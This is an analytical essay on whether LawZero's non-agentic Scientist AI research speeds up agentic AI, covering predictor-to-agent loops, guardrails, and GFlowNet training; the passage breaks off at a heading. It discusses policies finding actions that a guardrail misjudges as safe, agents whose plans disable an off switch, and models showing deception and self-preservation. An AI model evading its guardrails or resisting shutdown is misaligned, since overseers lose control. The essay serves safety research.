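# Whether research on non-agentic probabilistic world models accelerates agentic AI development

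## The claim and the systems it is about

Some AI safety researchers want to build systems that predict and explain the world without pursuing goals. One objection is that a system must predict well to act well, so better methods of prediction could end up inside the goal-pursuing systems that these researchers hope to replace. Research intended to make AI safer would then speed up the development of the more dangerous kind.

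The main effort of this kind is the Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. The objection also applies to similar research elsewhere, but LawZero has published its design in enough detail to examine part by part.

### Agents and predictors

An agent is an AI system that chooses actions to achieve goals, usually over many steps. A coding agent, for example, receives a bug report, edits some files, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. In a chess program, this might be a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a move. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that a policy can propose a move instantly or search through many possible continuations before choosing one. Either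 way, they write, knowing how the world works helps. The objection rests on this premise, which the designers of the Scientist AI accept.

A non-agentic predictor returns probabilities for statements, and its training does not reward it for favoring any outcome in the world. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. An ordinary language model also produces probabilities, but they are for the next word in a text, not for whether the text is true.

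Three more terms describe what goes into such a predictor, and all three will matter for agents as well.

A world model is a learned model of how the world behaves that predicts what would follow from an event or an action. For example, a traffic model might forecast the jam after a bridge closes. A world model that also represents cause and effect is a causal model. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, but a causal model would show that pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one.

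Amortized inference is a way of answering probabilistic questions quickly. Bengio and his coauthors illustrate the need for it with wet grass. Estimating how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining is fairly easy. The reverse question, how likely rain is given wet grass, requires adding up every other explanation (snow, sleet, a sprinkler) and every combination of them, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of explanations. With amortized inference, developers do this work in advance by training a neural network once on many such questions. The network can then give an approximate answer in a single quick pass.

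Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives the favorite a 70% chance in each of a hundred football matches, about seventy favorites should win. A newcomer who is certain that the team with the star player will win is badly calibrated, and so is a pundit who hedges every forecast to protect a reputation. Someone who knows nothing about the teams can still be well calibrated by always quoting how often favorites win in general.

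### The design of 2025

The Scientist AI of 2025 has two components. The world model generates theories that explain a set of observations in terms of causes and effects. The inference machine uses those theories to answer questions.

The world model weighs many theories by Bayes' rule. A theory's weight is proportional to how probable it makes the observed data, multiplied by how plausible it was beforehand. Bengio and colleagues treat simpler theories as more plausible, with plausibility falling exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. If each extra bit halves the weight and two theories fit the data equally well, one that is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the other's weight.

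The inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. Ideally this is an average over all the theories:

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data)

Nobody can compute this sum exactly for a rich set of theories, so the designers plan to train a neural network to approximate it, which is amortized inference again. One option they have in mind is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to build objects step by step so that it produces each object with probability proportional to a given score.

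The averaging is meant to improve safety. Suppose two theories explain the evidence equally well, and one implies a 90% chance that some action will kill people while the other implies none. The average is 45%, which is more than enough reason not to take the action. A network trained in the usual way can converge on either theory alone, since both fit the data, and may therefore estimate the risk as zero.

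Bengio and his coauthors also expect a separate world model to reduce the amount of real-world data that training requires, because describing how the world works is usually much simpler than answering questions about it. In the board game Go, for example, the rules fit on about a page of code, while strong play takes a large neural network. AlphaGo, the program that became superhuman at the game, could train on synthetic games generated from the rules, whereas a program that only imitated people would have been limited to the games of human experts. Similarly, the Scientist AI's world model should be able to generate training examples for its inference machine. This argument bears directly on the objection because AlphaGo, the example used to show the advantage of a non-agentic predictor, is itself a narrow agent that picks moves in order to win.

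In 2025 it was an open question whether any of this works at the scale of leading models. The designers wrote that researchers had tried these inference methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate.

### The three pillars of agency

LawZero's argument that such a system is not an agent rests on dividing agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, gives short examples of each.

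Affordances are the actions available to a system. A kitchen scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.

Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it favors winning over losing. An image classifier trained only to match its data does not have it, but it acquires a kind of preference if its developers give one class double weight during training.

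Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning, and the ability to use knowledge efficiently.

According to the 2025 paper, a system needs all three pillars to pose a risk of escaping human control, so removing any one would prevent most of that risk. The Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals and very few affordances, since it can only report probabilities. Its designers restrict both goals and affordances in case one restriction fails.

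Fornasiere and coauthors keep only one of the pillars of agency, intelligence, and they want as much of it as possible. The objection is strong here because anyone building an agent wants intelligence too, and the missing pillars may not be hard to add back. Their own example is a language model that only predicts text. They write that it has no goals as a predictor, but that developers can easily supply some through further training or through a scaffold, which is ordinary code around the model that sends it queries, keeps memory, calls tools and carries out actions.

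### The design of 2026

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more formal version. It still separates the part that proposes explanations from the part that assigns probabilities, and it adds much more detail about the input data and the checks on the output.

The process starts with a step called contextualization, which sorts every record in the data into two categories. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results enter as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a "communication act", a record that a particular source made a particular statement at a particular time. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would tend to repeat the claim. After contextualization, the same text would only teach the model more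 about the people who make the claim. Whether the Earth is flat would remain an unobserved quantity that the system has to estimate from all the evidence.

The Predictor then learns to estimate the probability of any statement given this dataset. It can answer directly or use an Explainer, a second learned component that proposes relevant intermediate statements. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch. The Predictor estimates how likely each step is to hold, and the system averages over several proposals. This resembles the chain of thought that current language models write before they answer, except that each step is a statement with its own probability.

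The most important training rule, consequence invariance, is that training must never reward the Predictor for what its answers cause in the world. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to forecast the World Cup. The player could make the forecast correct by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. To prevent this, the designers exclude reinforcement learning (training by reward for results) wherever the reward depends on what the predictions bring about. They also forbid developers from choosing among saved versions of the Predictor by how well their forecasts turned out after release. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked.

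The whole system acts only through a scaffold, which includes a guardrail that estimates the harm an answer or action could do and blocks it above a threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. Before releasing that number, the scaffold obtains the probability that releasing it would lead to one of the harms on the designers' list, and the probability of the same harms if it released nothing. The first probability is 30%, which is far too high, so the user receives a symbol meaning "no prediction".

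A theorem in the 2026 paper bounds the chance that training this design produces a dangerous Predictor, defined as one that would cause serious harm with more than a set probability even behind the guardrail. Under the paper's assumptions, that chance is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that this product is small, because serious harm would take coordinated errors across many answers and nothing in the training signal favors such coordination.

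No one has yet shown how to fully meet the theorem's requirements. For contextualization, for instance, the paper lists requirements but gives no finished algorithm. Even if every assumption holds, the result covers only hidden goals inside the Predictor. The paper excludes deliberate misuse and the safety of agents that people build on top of the Predictor, and its abstract states that the guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor as part of an agentic system. The safety case therefore does not answer the objection, because even a perfectly honest Predictor with no goals could do the forecasting for someone else's agent.

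### Where the program stands

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio presented LawZero as a response to signs of deception and self-preservation in leading AI models. The organization grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded, and launched in June 2025 with US$30 million. By August, after a grant from the Gates Foundation, the total had passed US$35 million (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). In July 2026, LawZero had roughly 40 staff and hoped to reach 100 within a year (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*).

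Its resources have since grown a great deal. On July 27, 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components of the Scientist AI at scale. On September 16, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. That maximum is several times what the organization had raised a year before. The plans include an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026).

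Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that watches other companies' agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions that the organization is also working on agentic extensions.

### The objection as a chain

The objection depends on counterfactual acceleration, which is how much sooner agents reach a given capability than they would have without the research. Showing that predictors and agents have parts in common is not enough, because almost everything in machine learning is useful to agents in some way. Five things have to be true for the acceleration to be large enough to count against the research.

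1. The research yields an advance. LawZero has to find something that works better than existing methods, and it may not. The missing algorithm for contextualization and the lack of tests at large scale are both reasons for doubt, although the new money and computing power improve its chances.

2. The advance transfers to agents. This will vary from one part of the design to another. Consequence invariance forbids the kind of reward by which developers commonly train agents, so as a training rule it has little to offer them. A better world model carries no such restriction.

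3. Agent builders adopt it. Companies often ignore published research, particularly when their own methods are improving quickly. In this case, however, LawZero would like them to pay attention. Its vice-president of development and operations, Catherine Saine, told Patriquin that she envisions working with companies such as Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, to integrate LawZero's core methodology into what they have built.

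4. They would not soon have had it anyway. If a company would have found the same method six months later, the research can have sped up that method by six months at most. GFlowNets and much of the other machinery that LawZero draws on were in print before LawZero existed.

5. The gain to agents outweighs whatever the research does to displace or restrain them. A good Scientist AI might take over scientific work that would otherwise go to agents, and a good guardrail might stop agents from doing harm. The guardrail complicates this, because Bengio and colleagues also expect it to enable the safe deployment of agents. If companies can sell agents that they would otherwise have held back, they have more reason to build them.

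The last condition differs from the others because a guardrail that blocks harmful actions can make the research worthwhile even if agents arrive somewhat sooner. Someone can therefore accept the first four conditions and still favor the work.

The objection needs all five to hold, so it is weaker than it looks if each is only likely. If each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 17%. But a research program produces many results, and the objection succeeds if all five hold for just one important result. This is a reason to examine the methods separately instead of asking whether the research as a whole accelerates agents.

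One kind of spillover, meaning the use of non-agentic research to build or improve agents, comes from published methods. Once LawZero publishes a training objective or a way of labeling data, it is available to everyone who reads the paper, and LawZero cannot take it back. An agent builder still needs skill and computing power to reproduce the method and fit it into a training run.

The other is the reuse of a finished system, which may require no training. The 2025 paper describes how a user could write a program that repeatedly asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answers, and feeds the resulting observations back in. The developer has some control over this kind of reuse. Fornasiere and colleagues expect to restrict access, and suggest that public users should not be able to ask about the behavior of agents. Such limits would not stop a company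 from copying the methods.

The two also differ in when they can be used and who could benefit. Methods have been spreading since the first papers came out, but nobody can reuse a Scientist AI until one exists. A finished predictor weaker than the leading companies' own models would be of little use to them, though it might be valuable to someone with no strong model. A published method can help those companies even if LawZero's own version is small, because they can run it with far more computing power.

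## How a predictor is turned into an agent

A trained predictor can become the core of an agent without further training. A developer has to write a scaffold that repeatedly queries the predictor about possible actions and carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. The agent's performance depends on the accuracy of the forecasts and on what the scaffold adds.

### The loop

Suppose a company wants its website to load in under two seconds by Friday. The scaffold gives a language model a description of the site and asks for twenty things to try, such as compressing the images, restarting the server or moving to a faster host. For each one, it sends the predictor a question of this form:

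P(goal achieved | do(action), context)

The goal is "the site loads in under two seconds on Friday", and the context is everything the scaffold has recorded so far. Say the predictor returns 0.55 for compressing the images, 0.40 for the new host and less for everything else. The scaffold runs a compression tool and measures the loading time again. It has fallen to 2.4 seconds, still above the target. The scaffold adds this measurement to the context and queries the predictor about the remaining actions. The new host may now get 0.70, so the scaffold tries that next.

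In causal notation, "do" marks an action that someone imposes rather than an event that someone observes. Predicting the effect of such an action requires a causal model. Administrators mostly restart servers that are already failing, so a system that had learned only correlations might associate restarts with failure and advise against them.

The Scientist AI's own safety depends on predicting the effects of actions. Bengio and colleagues require developers to train the Predictor on questions with "do" in them, because the guardrail has to forecast what releasing an answer would do. The guardrail blocks an answer if the predicted probability of harm is too high. An agent builder can use the same kind of forecast to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then write a loop that picks the most likely one. A general predictor that works for the guardrail can therefore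 work for an agent too, although a narrow one trained only to forecast harm might not.

The 2025 Scientist AI paper describes a loop that queries the predictor for what an agent would do, rather than for what each action would achieve. This amounts to imitation, so the result should resemble the agents in the training data. Scoring actions by their predicted effects matters more for capability, because it can select an action that those agents would rarely have chosen.

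### What the scaffold has to supply

The predictor only scores actions, so the scaffold needs a way to propose them. An agent that writes emails cannot score every option, because there are 10^200 possible sequences of fifty words from a vocabulary of 10,000. An ordinary language model can supply a shortlist, and in principle so can the predictor. Bengio and colleagues argue that a scaffold could recover next-word prediction from the predictor by querying it for the probability that each candidate word comes next. The scaffold could then generate the steps that a skilled engineer would probably try. They have not tested this, but if it works, an agent builder would not need a separate language model.

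The scaffold also has to provide memory, because the predictor is stateless. It stores nothing between queries, and its answer depends only on the current query. The scaffold therefore saves a log of actions and results and includes it in each new query. In 2025, the designers described this step as the way to convert their system into an agent, and wrote that they wanted to avoid it, at least in non-agentic uses.

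A log eventually becomes too long to fit in a query. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that the Scientist AI would need retraining or fine-tuning to absorb a large amount of new experience, and that LawZero could adopt whatever solutions companies and universities find for the same problem in their own models.

The scaffold also operates the tools. It runs code, sends emails and reads the results. Bengio and colleagues put tool use in the scaffold even for non-agentic purposes such as database lookups, with two conditions. New documents must go through contextualization before the Predictor sees them, and any learned component that picks tools must be judged by whether predictions improve, not by its effects in the world. Someone building an agent to affect the world can ignore the second condition.

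Writing this code takes few resources compared with training the predictor, but running it can take a lot of compute. If the scaffold considers twenty actions at each step and averages over ten explanations for each action, a task of 200 steps takes 40,000 evaluations. A trained policy that proposes one action at a time would need 200. Looking ahead takes far more compute, since twenty options at each of five steps make 3.2 million possible sequences. Forecasting errors also grow over long sequences. A builder can avoid much of this computation by training a policy to imitate the loop's choices.

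Making the forecasts good enough to act on also takes work. Wiblin recalled that, a year or two earlier, AI models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page, and developers had to do a lot of extra training to fix this. A predictor trained mainly on text and scientific data might be equally poor at judging what happens when someone clicks a particular button. Bengio proposed training it on records of what agents did and what happened next. These records could come from any agent, whereas some forms of reinforcement learning need fresh experience from the agent being trained.

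Converting a predictor into an agent is less simple than the short loop suggests, because a predictor that can run a web-browsing agent needs to have learned a lot about browsing the web. The companies that already operate agents probably have the most records of such tasks, so they would be well placed to use LawZero's training method for agents.

### Why search finds the predictor's mistakes

A small calculation shows how much a predictor can add to an agent, and how errors limit the gain. Suppose that one plan in 20 is good and succeeds 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 2% of the time. An agent that picks a plan at random succeeds about 6% of the time:

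0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.064

Now let the scaffold generate 20 plans at random and use the one that a perfect predictor rates highest. The chance that at least one of the 20 is good is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The agent's success rate is then:

0.64 × 0.90 + 0.36 × 0.02 ≈ 0.58

The agent succeeds nine times as often as before, although the source of its plans has not improved at all.

Suppose instead that the predictor rates every good plan as good, but also one bad plan in ten. An average batch of 20 contains one good plan and about two bad ones that the scaffold cannot distinguish from it. The scaffold therefore picks a good plan only about a third of the time, and the success rate falls to 31%. Generating more plans hardly helps, because the extra bad plans pass at the same rate.

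Errors do more damage if they rank bad plans above good ones. For example, a predictor could be right about 99 of every 100 bad plans but give the other one a score of 0.99, above the 0.90 that a good plan receives. The table compares the three predictors as the scaffold generates more plans.

| Plans compared | Success with a perfect predictor | Success if one bad plan in 10 looks as good as a good one | Success if one bad plan in 100 looks better than a good one |
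|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 20 | 58% | 31% | 49% |
| 100 | 89% | 32% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 32% | 2% |

In the last column, some search helps the agent, but too much makes it worse. Picking the highest score out of many selects for good plans, but also for plans that the predictor overrates. A batch of 1,000 plans contains nine or ten overrated ones, and the scaffold picks one of them almost every time, so it would do better to choose at random. Yet the predictor would be right about 99% of the time if it were tested on randomly chosen plans.

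The Scientist AI's designers acknowledged this problem in 2025, writing that optimizing a policy against an overconfident world model turns up "false treasures", which exist in the model and not in reality. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, the share of queries on which the Predictor is confidently wrong shrinks toward zero as training continues. But after any finite amount of training, a few such queries may remain, and an agent that searches widely is likely to find them.

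The table poses a problem for the objection. Eliminating the last 1% of errors raises an agent's success rate from 2% to 90% when it considers 1,000 plans, but makes no difference when it considers only one. LawZero wants to build a predictor that is rarely confident and wrong, and that predictor would be most useful to developers whose agents consider the most plans. The numbers are invented, and real errors may be milder or easier to spot, but a better predictor would still help more when an agent considers more plans.

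### What the designers concede

In 2025, the designers listed the conversion loop as a form of misuse, alongside designing bioweapons and writing propaganda. They added that a user might create an agent this way by accident. They proposed having a guardrail check each question and answer, but wrote that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties.

They also recognized that the loop could bring back the dangers they were trying to avoid. Searching for plans that are likely to succeed can resemble maximizing a reward, even if nobody has trained the system with rewards. If the goal is to keep an online service running for a year, a plan that includes disabling the off switch may get a high score, because the service is more likely to stay up if nobody can switch it off. An accurate predictor can give this score without having any goals of its own.

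Bengio and colleagues leave safety cases for agents built on the Predictor to future work. One difficulty is that the safe option in their safety argument is to withhold an answer, but an agent steering a car cannot simply stop steering. They note that agents would need a cautious fallback action instead. Another difficulty is that many outputs may each pass the guardrail and still cause harm together. If each of 1,000 actions had an independent 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one did would be 63%.

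Even the non-agentic design leaves some choices to the scaffold. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of an election forecast so widely trusted that people vote for whoever it favors. A forecast of 90% for one candidate might make that candidate 90% likely to win, and a forecast of 10% might make the same candidate 10% likely to win. Both forecasts would be accurate, and the choice between them would help to decide the election. The condition for such a forecast q is that it remains correct once people have seen it:

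q = P(outcome | do(publish q), context)

If several values of q satisfy this, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. The designers deliberately put this limited form of agency in the scaffold so that it does not arise unseen inside the Predictor.

Critics of non-agentic AI have given the example of a network that labels chess moves as good or bad and is trained only to match the labels in a database. By LawZero's definition, it has no goals. But anyone can list the legal moves in a position, run the network on each one and play the move with the best label. This turns the network into a chess player without changing its weights. If this is right, "non-agentic" describes how people use a system, not a lasting property of it.

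The chess example shows convincingly that whatever makes the classifier better at labeling moves also makes the player stronger. It is less of a problem for LawZero's safety argument, which is about goals that nobody chose. The classifier still has no goal that mislabeling a move would serve, and the player has only the goal its programmer gave it. Chess is also an unusually easy case, because the rules provide a short list of possible actions, the board shows nearly everything that matters about the past, and moving a piece takes no skill. Someone who wants an agent to run a website has to provide a list of possible actions, a record of the relevant past, and a way to carry the actions out.

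### The agentic Scientist AI

Wiblin raised the criticism that it would be too easy to turn such a predictor into an agent by asking which actions would achieve a goal. Bengio did not dispute this. When Wiblin asked whether the idea was now to do something like that while keeping the original safety properties, Bengio answered "Yes, exactly". According to the interview with 80,000 Hours, LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI, built from the same kind of predictor and meant to have the same kind of guarantees. Bengio said he could have explained the program better, because his talks had focused on the non-agentic part while the world is demanding agents.

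The method is a version of the loop in which the system queries the predictor for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Suppose one action has an 80% chance of success and a 2% chance of harm, while another has a 90% chance of success and a 30% chance of harm. If success and harm are independent, the chance of succeeding without harm is 78% for the safer action and 63% for the riskier one. The system therefore takes the safer action, whereas an agent that maximized only the chance of success would take the riskier one.

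Bengio's main worry about this arrangement, noted in the table, is that if one team trains the policy and another trains the guardrail, a capable enough policy can find actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. He called the fully adversarial case hopeless, because no neural network is free of errors. He proposes two defenses. First, the network would estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system could reject actions it cannot judge. Second, one network would serve as both policy and guardrail, so that the developers could keep the policy from being optimized too far in areas where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain.

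The table's numbers give an idea of how much the first defense could help. Suppose the predictor that overrates one bad plan in 100 can flag nine in ten of the overrated plans as too uncertain to use, without flagging any good ones. With 100 plans to choose from, the agent's success rate rises from 36% to 82%. With 1,000 plans it is 36% again, because the wider search finds the errors that remain. The defense lets the agent search about ten times as many plans before its success rate falls that low, so the limit on optimization is still necessary.

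This calculation concerns success at the user's goal, not safety. The uncertainty estimates that stop an agent from acting on a false forecast of safety also stop it from wasting effort on plans that will not work. LawZero therefore probably cannot publish this defense without also publishing something useful to people who care only about performance.

Bengio wants a guarantee for the agent similar to the one for the Predictor. The chance that the agent achieves a "challenging and harmful" goal of its own should be extremely small. A goal is challenging if a randomly initialized network could achieve it only by incredible luck. Bengio said in the interview that the same kind of mathematics would establish this guarantee, but the theorem he and his colleagues later published covers only the Predictor, so the guarantee for agents is still a plan.

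Bengio told 80,000 Hours that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. A company in a hurry would also have a reason to weaken the safety goal, because the agent could then choose the action with the 90% chance of success.

### Whether such agents would be more capable

Bengio expects the Scientist AI to be better than current models given the same data and computing power. One reason is that the steps of its reasoning would have to fit together somewhat like those of a proof, whereas a current model's chain of thought can contain plausible steps that do not support the conclusion. The other reason is that it would learn causal mechanisms, which mostly stay the same when circumstances change, so it should cope better with situations unlike those in its training data. Agents often end up in such situations, partly because their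 own actions change the circumstances.

Wiblin was skeptical, saying that companies would be putting more money and people into the approach if it were really more capable. Bengio replied that they did not really understand it, since he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods. The first explanation is weaker now that the theory of the Predictor has been published, in July 2026. He may well be right about competition, which matters for the objection because a method will not speed up a company that is too busy to look at it.

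Wiblin also wondered whether a system that learned about truth mainly from mathematics, computing and the hard sciences would apply what it had learned to subjects such as psychology and geopolitics, which have few verified facts. He could imagine it working well or failing completely. Bengio expected that if it failed, the system would be uncertain and give probabilities far from 0 and 1. This would be a reasonable outcome for a guardrail, which can refuse to approve an action, but an agent that is unsure about every action involving people would not be much use as an assistant or a negotiator.

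Experiments could settle part of this. LawZero plans to train models with fewer than about ten billion weights from scratch and compare them with open models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune larger existing models, which gives up the mathematical guarantee but should produce more competent models. Bengio said that most of the open models his team tried did worse on benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had tuned them too closely to the benchmarks. That makes it hard to tell whether a drop in scores comes from the new training objective. Until there are results, the claim of greater capability rests on theoretical arguments and related research into causal learning.

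### From replacing agents to building safer ones

If the mathematics can be extended, Bengio's reply will answer the worry that any agent made from a predictor must be dangerous. Even then, it will not answer the worry that the research will bring capable agents sooner. Turning predictors into agents, once a side effect that critics pointed out and the designers hoped to prevent, is now part of the research plan.

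The change is smaller than it first appears, because the designers had not permanently ruled out agents in 2025. They called strictly non-agentic AI the safest form, but suggested that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails, might be a good starting point for safer agents. They also suggested that the world might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one. The order of the work has changed. Under the 2025 plan, human scientists would use a trustworthy non-agentic system to find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible. By the time of the interview, Bengio was already designing the agentic version, although the non-agentic one did not yet exist.

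LawZero can therefore no longer defend its research by saying that it leads away from agents, but it has a stronger argument that companies will build agents anyway and that its own would be safer. Bengio also argued to 80,000 Hours that governments would find it easier to regulate AI if they could point to a competitive system that was demonstrably safe, because they would no longer fear that safety rules would hand the lead to another country. If he is right, the existence of a safe design could slow the development of unsafe ones.

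But this defense works only if the safe agents are good enough for people to choose them, and in that case LawZero will have helped to make capable agents. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might bet on the Scientist AI to leap ahead. Bengio found this plausible, though he would prefer a coalition of governments to do it. Either way, the frontier would have one more serious competitor, and the leading companies might respond by moving faster, even if they never used LawZero's methods.

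The strongest reason to expect little acceleration from a Scientist AI agent itself is that it may arrive late. Bengio said that it would have to be about as large as the leading models and trained with similar computing power, which LawZero could not afford on its own, and that it might take years rather than months. The leading companies already sell agents that can do a day's skilled programming work, and those will have improved by then. If a Scientist AI agent performs only about as well as the agents available when it arrives, it cannot have brought that level of capability forward. Any earlier effect would have to come from the methods LawZero publishes while developing it.

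## Amortized inference and the training of agents

Among the methods behind the Scientist AI, amortized inference has the clearest record of use in training ordinary language models. Researchers at Mila, including Bengio, used it for this in 2023. By July 2026, a team at Microsoft Research had used a later version to make a model with 235 billion parameters better at math. The method is closely related to the reinforcement learning that companies already use on their agents, so it is easy to transfer to agent training, but agent builders may gain less from it than the successful experiments suggest.

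### Why exact inference takes too long

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, give the example of a story with a missing middle. It begins "The cat was hungry" and ends "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry". A likely middle is "She ate a mouse", but many other sentences would fit. By Bayes' rule, the probability of any one of them is:

P(middle | start, end) = P(start, middle, end) / Σ P(start, m, end)

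The sum runs over every possible middle m. A language model can easily compute the top of the fraction by multiplying the probabilities it gives to successive words, but the sum has far too many terms to compute. Writing the middle from left to right doesn't work either, because the model's next-word probabilities take account of the beginning of the story but not the end.

Hu and colleagues treat reasoning as the same kind of problem. The question is the start, the answer is the end, and the chain of thought is the middle. For the Scientist AI, the middle would be a theory or a set of intermediate statements that explains some observations.

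An older technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts with a candidate explanation and makes a long series of random changes, favoring those that improve the fit. It has to start again for each new question, and it can get stuck near one kind of explanation when there are several good ones. Amortized inference does this work during training instead. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) uses a simple version of this approach to approximate a sum with too many terms to add up.

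Suppose one theory has a weight of 70% and predicts a 90% chance of rain, while another has a weight of 30% and predicts 20%. The exact answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. Developers can train a network to estimate this without computing the sum. They repeatedly draw one theory at random according to its weight and train the network to match that theory's prediction, using squared error as the penalty. The target is 0.9 seven times in ten and 0.2 the other three times, so the output with the smallest average penalty is 0.69. This still works with billions of theories, because each training step uses only one.

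But the trick works only if developers can sample theories in proportion to their weight, which is the original problem. GFlowNets are meant to solve it by training a network to do the sampling.

### The trajectory balance loss

When a GFlowNet builds a text, each step adds a token, which is a word or part of a word, and the whole sequence of steps is a trajectory. A common way to train such a model is to minimize the trajectory balance loss:

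(log Z + log P(y | x) − log R(y))²

- x is the prompt, and y is a complete text that the model could write in response.
- P(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn.
- R(y) is the score of y, a positive number that the developers choose how to compute.
- Z is the total score of all possible responses to x. Nobody can add these up, so developers train a small network to guess Z or estimate it from a batch of responses.

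The loss is zero when Z × P(y | x) equals R(y). If this holds for every text y, the model generates each one with probability R(y)/Z, in proportion to its score.

If a prompt has only two possible responses, which score 3 and 1, then Z is 4, and the loss is zero when the model writes the first response 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time. Reinforcement learning that only maximizes the average score would instead train the model to always write the first response, because that raises the average from 2.5 to 3.

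A system that weighs theories needs the 75/25 split. If the scores measure how well two theories explain the evidence, a model that always gives the first leaves out a theory with a one-in-four chance of being right. Hu and colleagues demonstrated the difference by asking a language model for random whole numbers up to 100. The model gave some numbers much more often than others. Training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, taught it to give valid numbers but left most of the bias, because all valid numbers earned the same reward and an even spread earned nothing extra. After GFlowNet training, the distribution was almost perfectly even.

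The loss also allows off-policy training, meaning that the training texts can come from any source, including older versions of the model, as long as every possible text has some chance of appearing. This works because a well-trained model satisfies the equation for every text. PPO and similar algorithms are on-policy, so they need fresh responses from the current model.

### The same optimum as reinforcement learning

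Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, called the reference model. The aim is to maximize:

average reward − β × KL(P ‖ P_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from those of the reference model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective writes each response with probability proportional to:

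P_ref(y | x) × exp(reward(y) / β)

If developers use this expression as the score R(y), trajectory balance has the same optimum. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) describes the formula as well known and shows that the best achievable value of the objective is, in effect, β log Z. The logarithm of a GFlowNet's total score, multiplied by β, is therefore what reinforcement learning researchers call a value function.

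The contrast between 75/25 and 100/0 then becomes a matter of degree. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, and a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The optimal model solves it 65% of the time with β at 0.5, and 99.98% of the time with β at 0.1. With a weak penalty, matching therefore has almost the same success rate as maximizing, but it still preserves the variety among equally good answers. If the reference model finds one correct proof three times as often as another, so does the optimal model, whatever the value of β.

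Several papers prove that the connection goes beyond a shared optimum. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin and Naumov, 2023) shows how to rewrite GFlowNet training as reinforcement learning that rewards a policy both for high scores and for keeping its choices random. Standard algorithms for this kind of reinforcement learning performed competitively with specialized GFlowNet methods. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) proves that trajectory balance, after a correction to the reward, is equivalent to path consistency learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. The correction matters for objects such as molecules, which a model can assemble in many orders, but is unnecessary for a language model, which writes each text in only one order. Hu and colleagues pointed out the same equivalence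 for the closely related loss they used in their experiments.

These proofs do not cover every kind of reinforcement learning. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) stresses that they concern objectives with a bonus for randomness, which differ from the standard goal of maximizing reward. But language model training often includes the KL penalty, which has much the same effect as this bonus.

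When a model learns only from its own fresh responses, even the training steps agree on average. Each step changes the model's weights in a direction that depends on the gradient of log P(y | x), and the average of this gradient over the model's own responses is zero:

Σ P(y | x) × ∇ log P(y | x) = ∇ Σ P(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

Log Z adds the same number to the error for every response, so it can make training more or less noisy but does not change the average step. That step is the same as in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Trajectory balance therefore offers agent builders something different mainly when they train on older responses.

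### Experiments in language models

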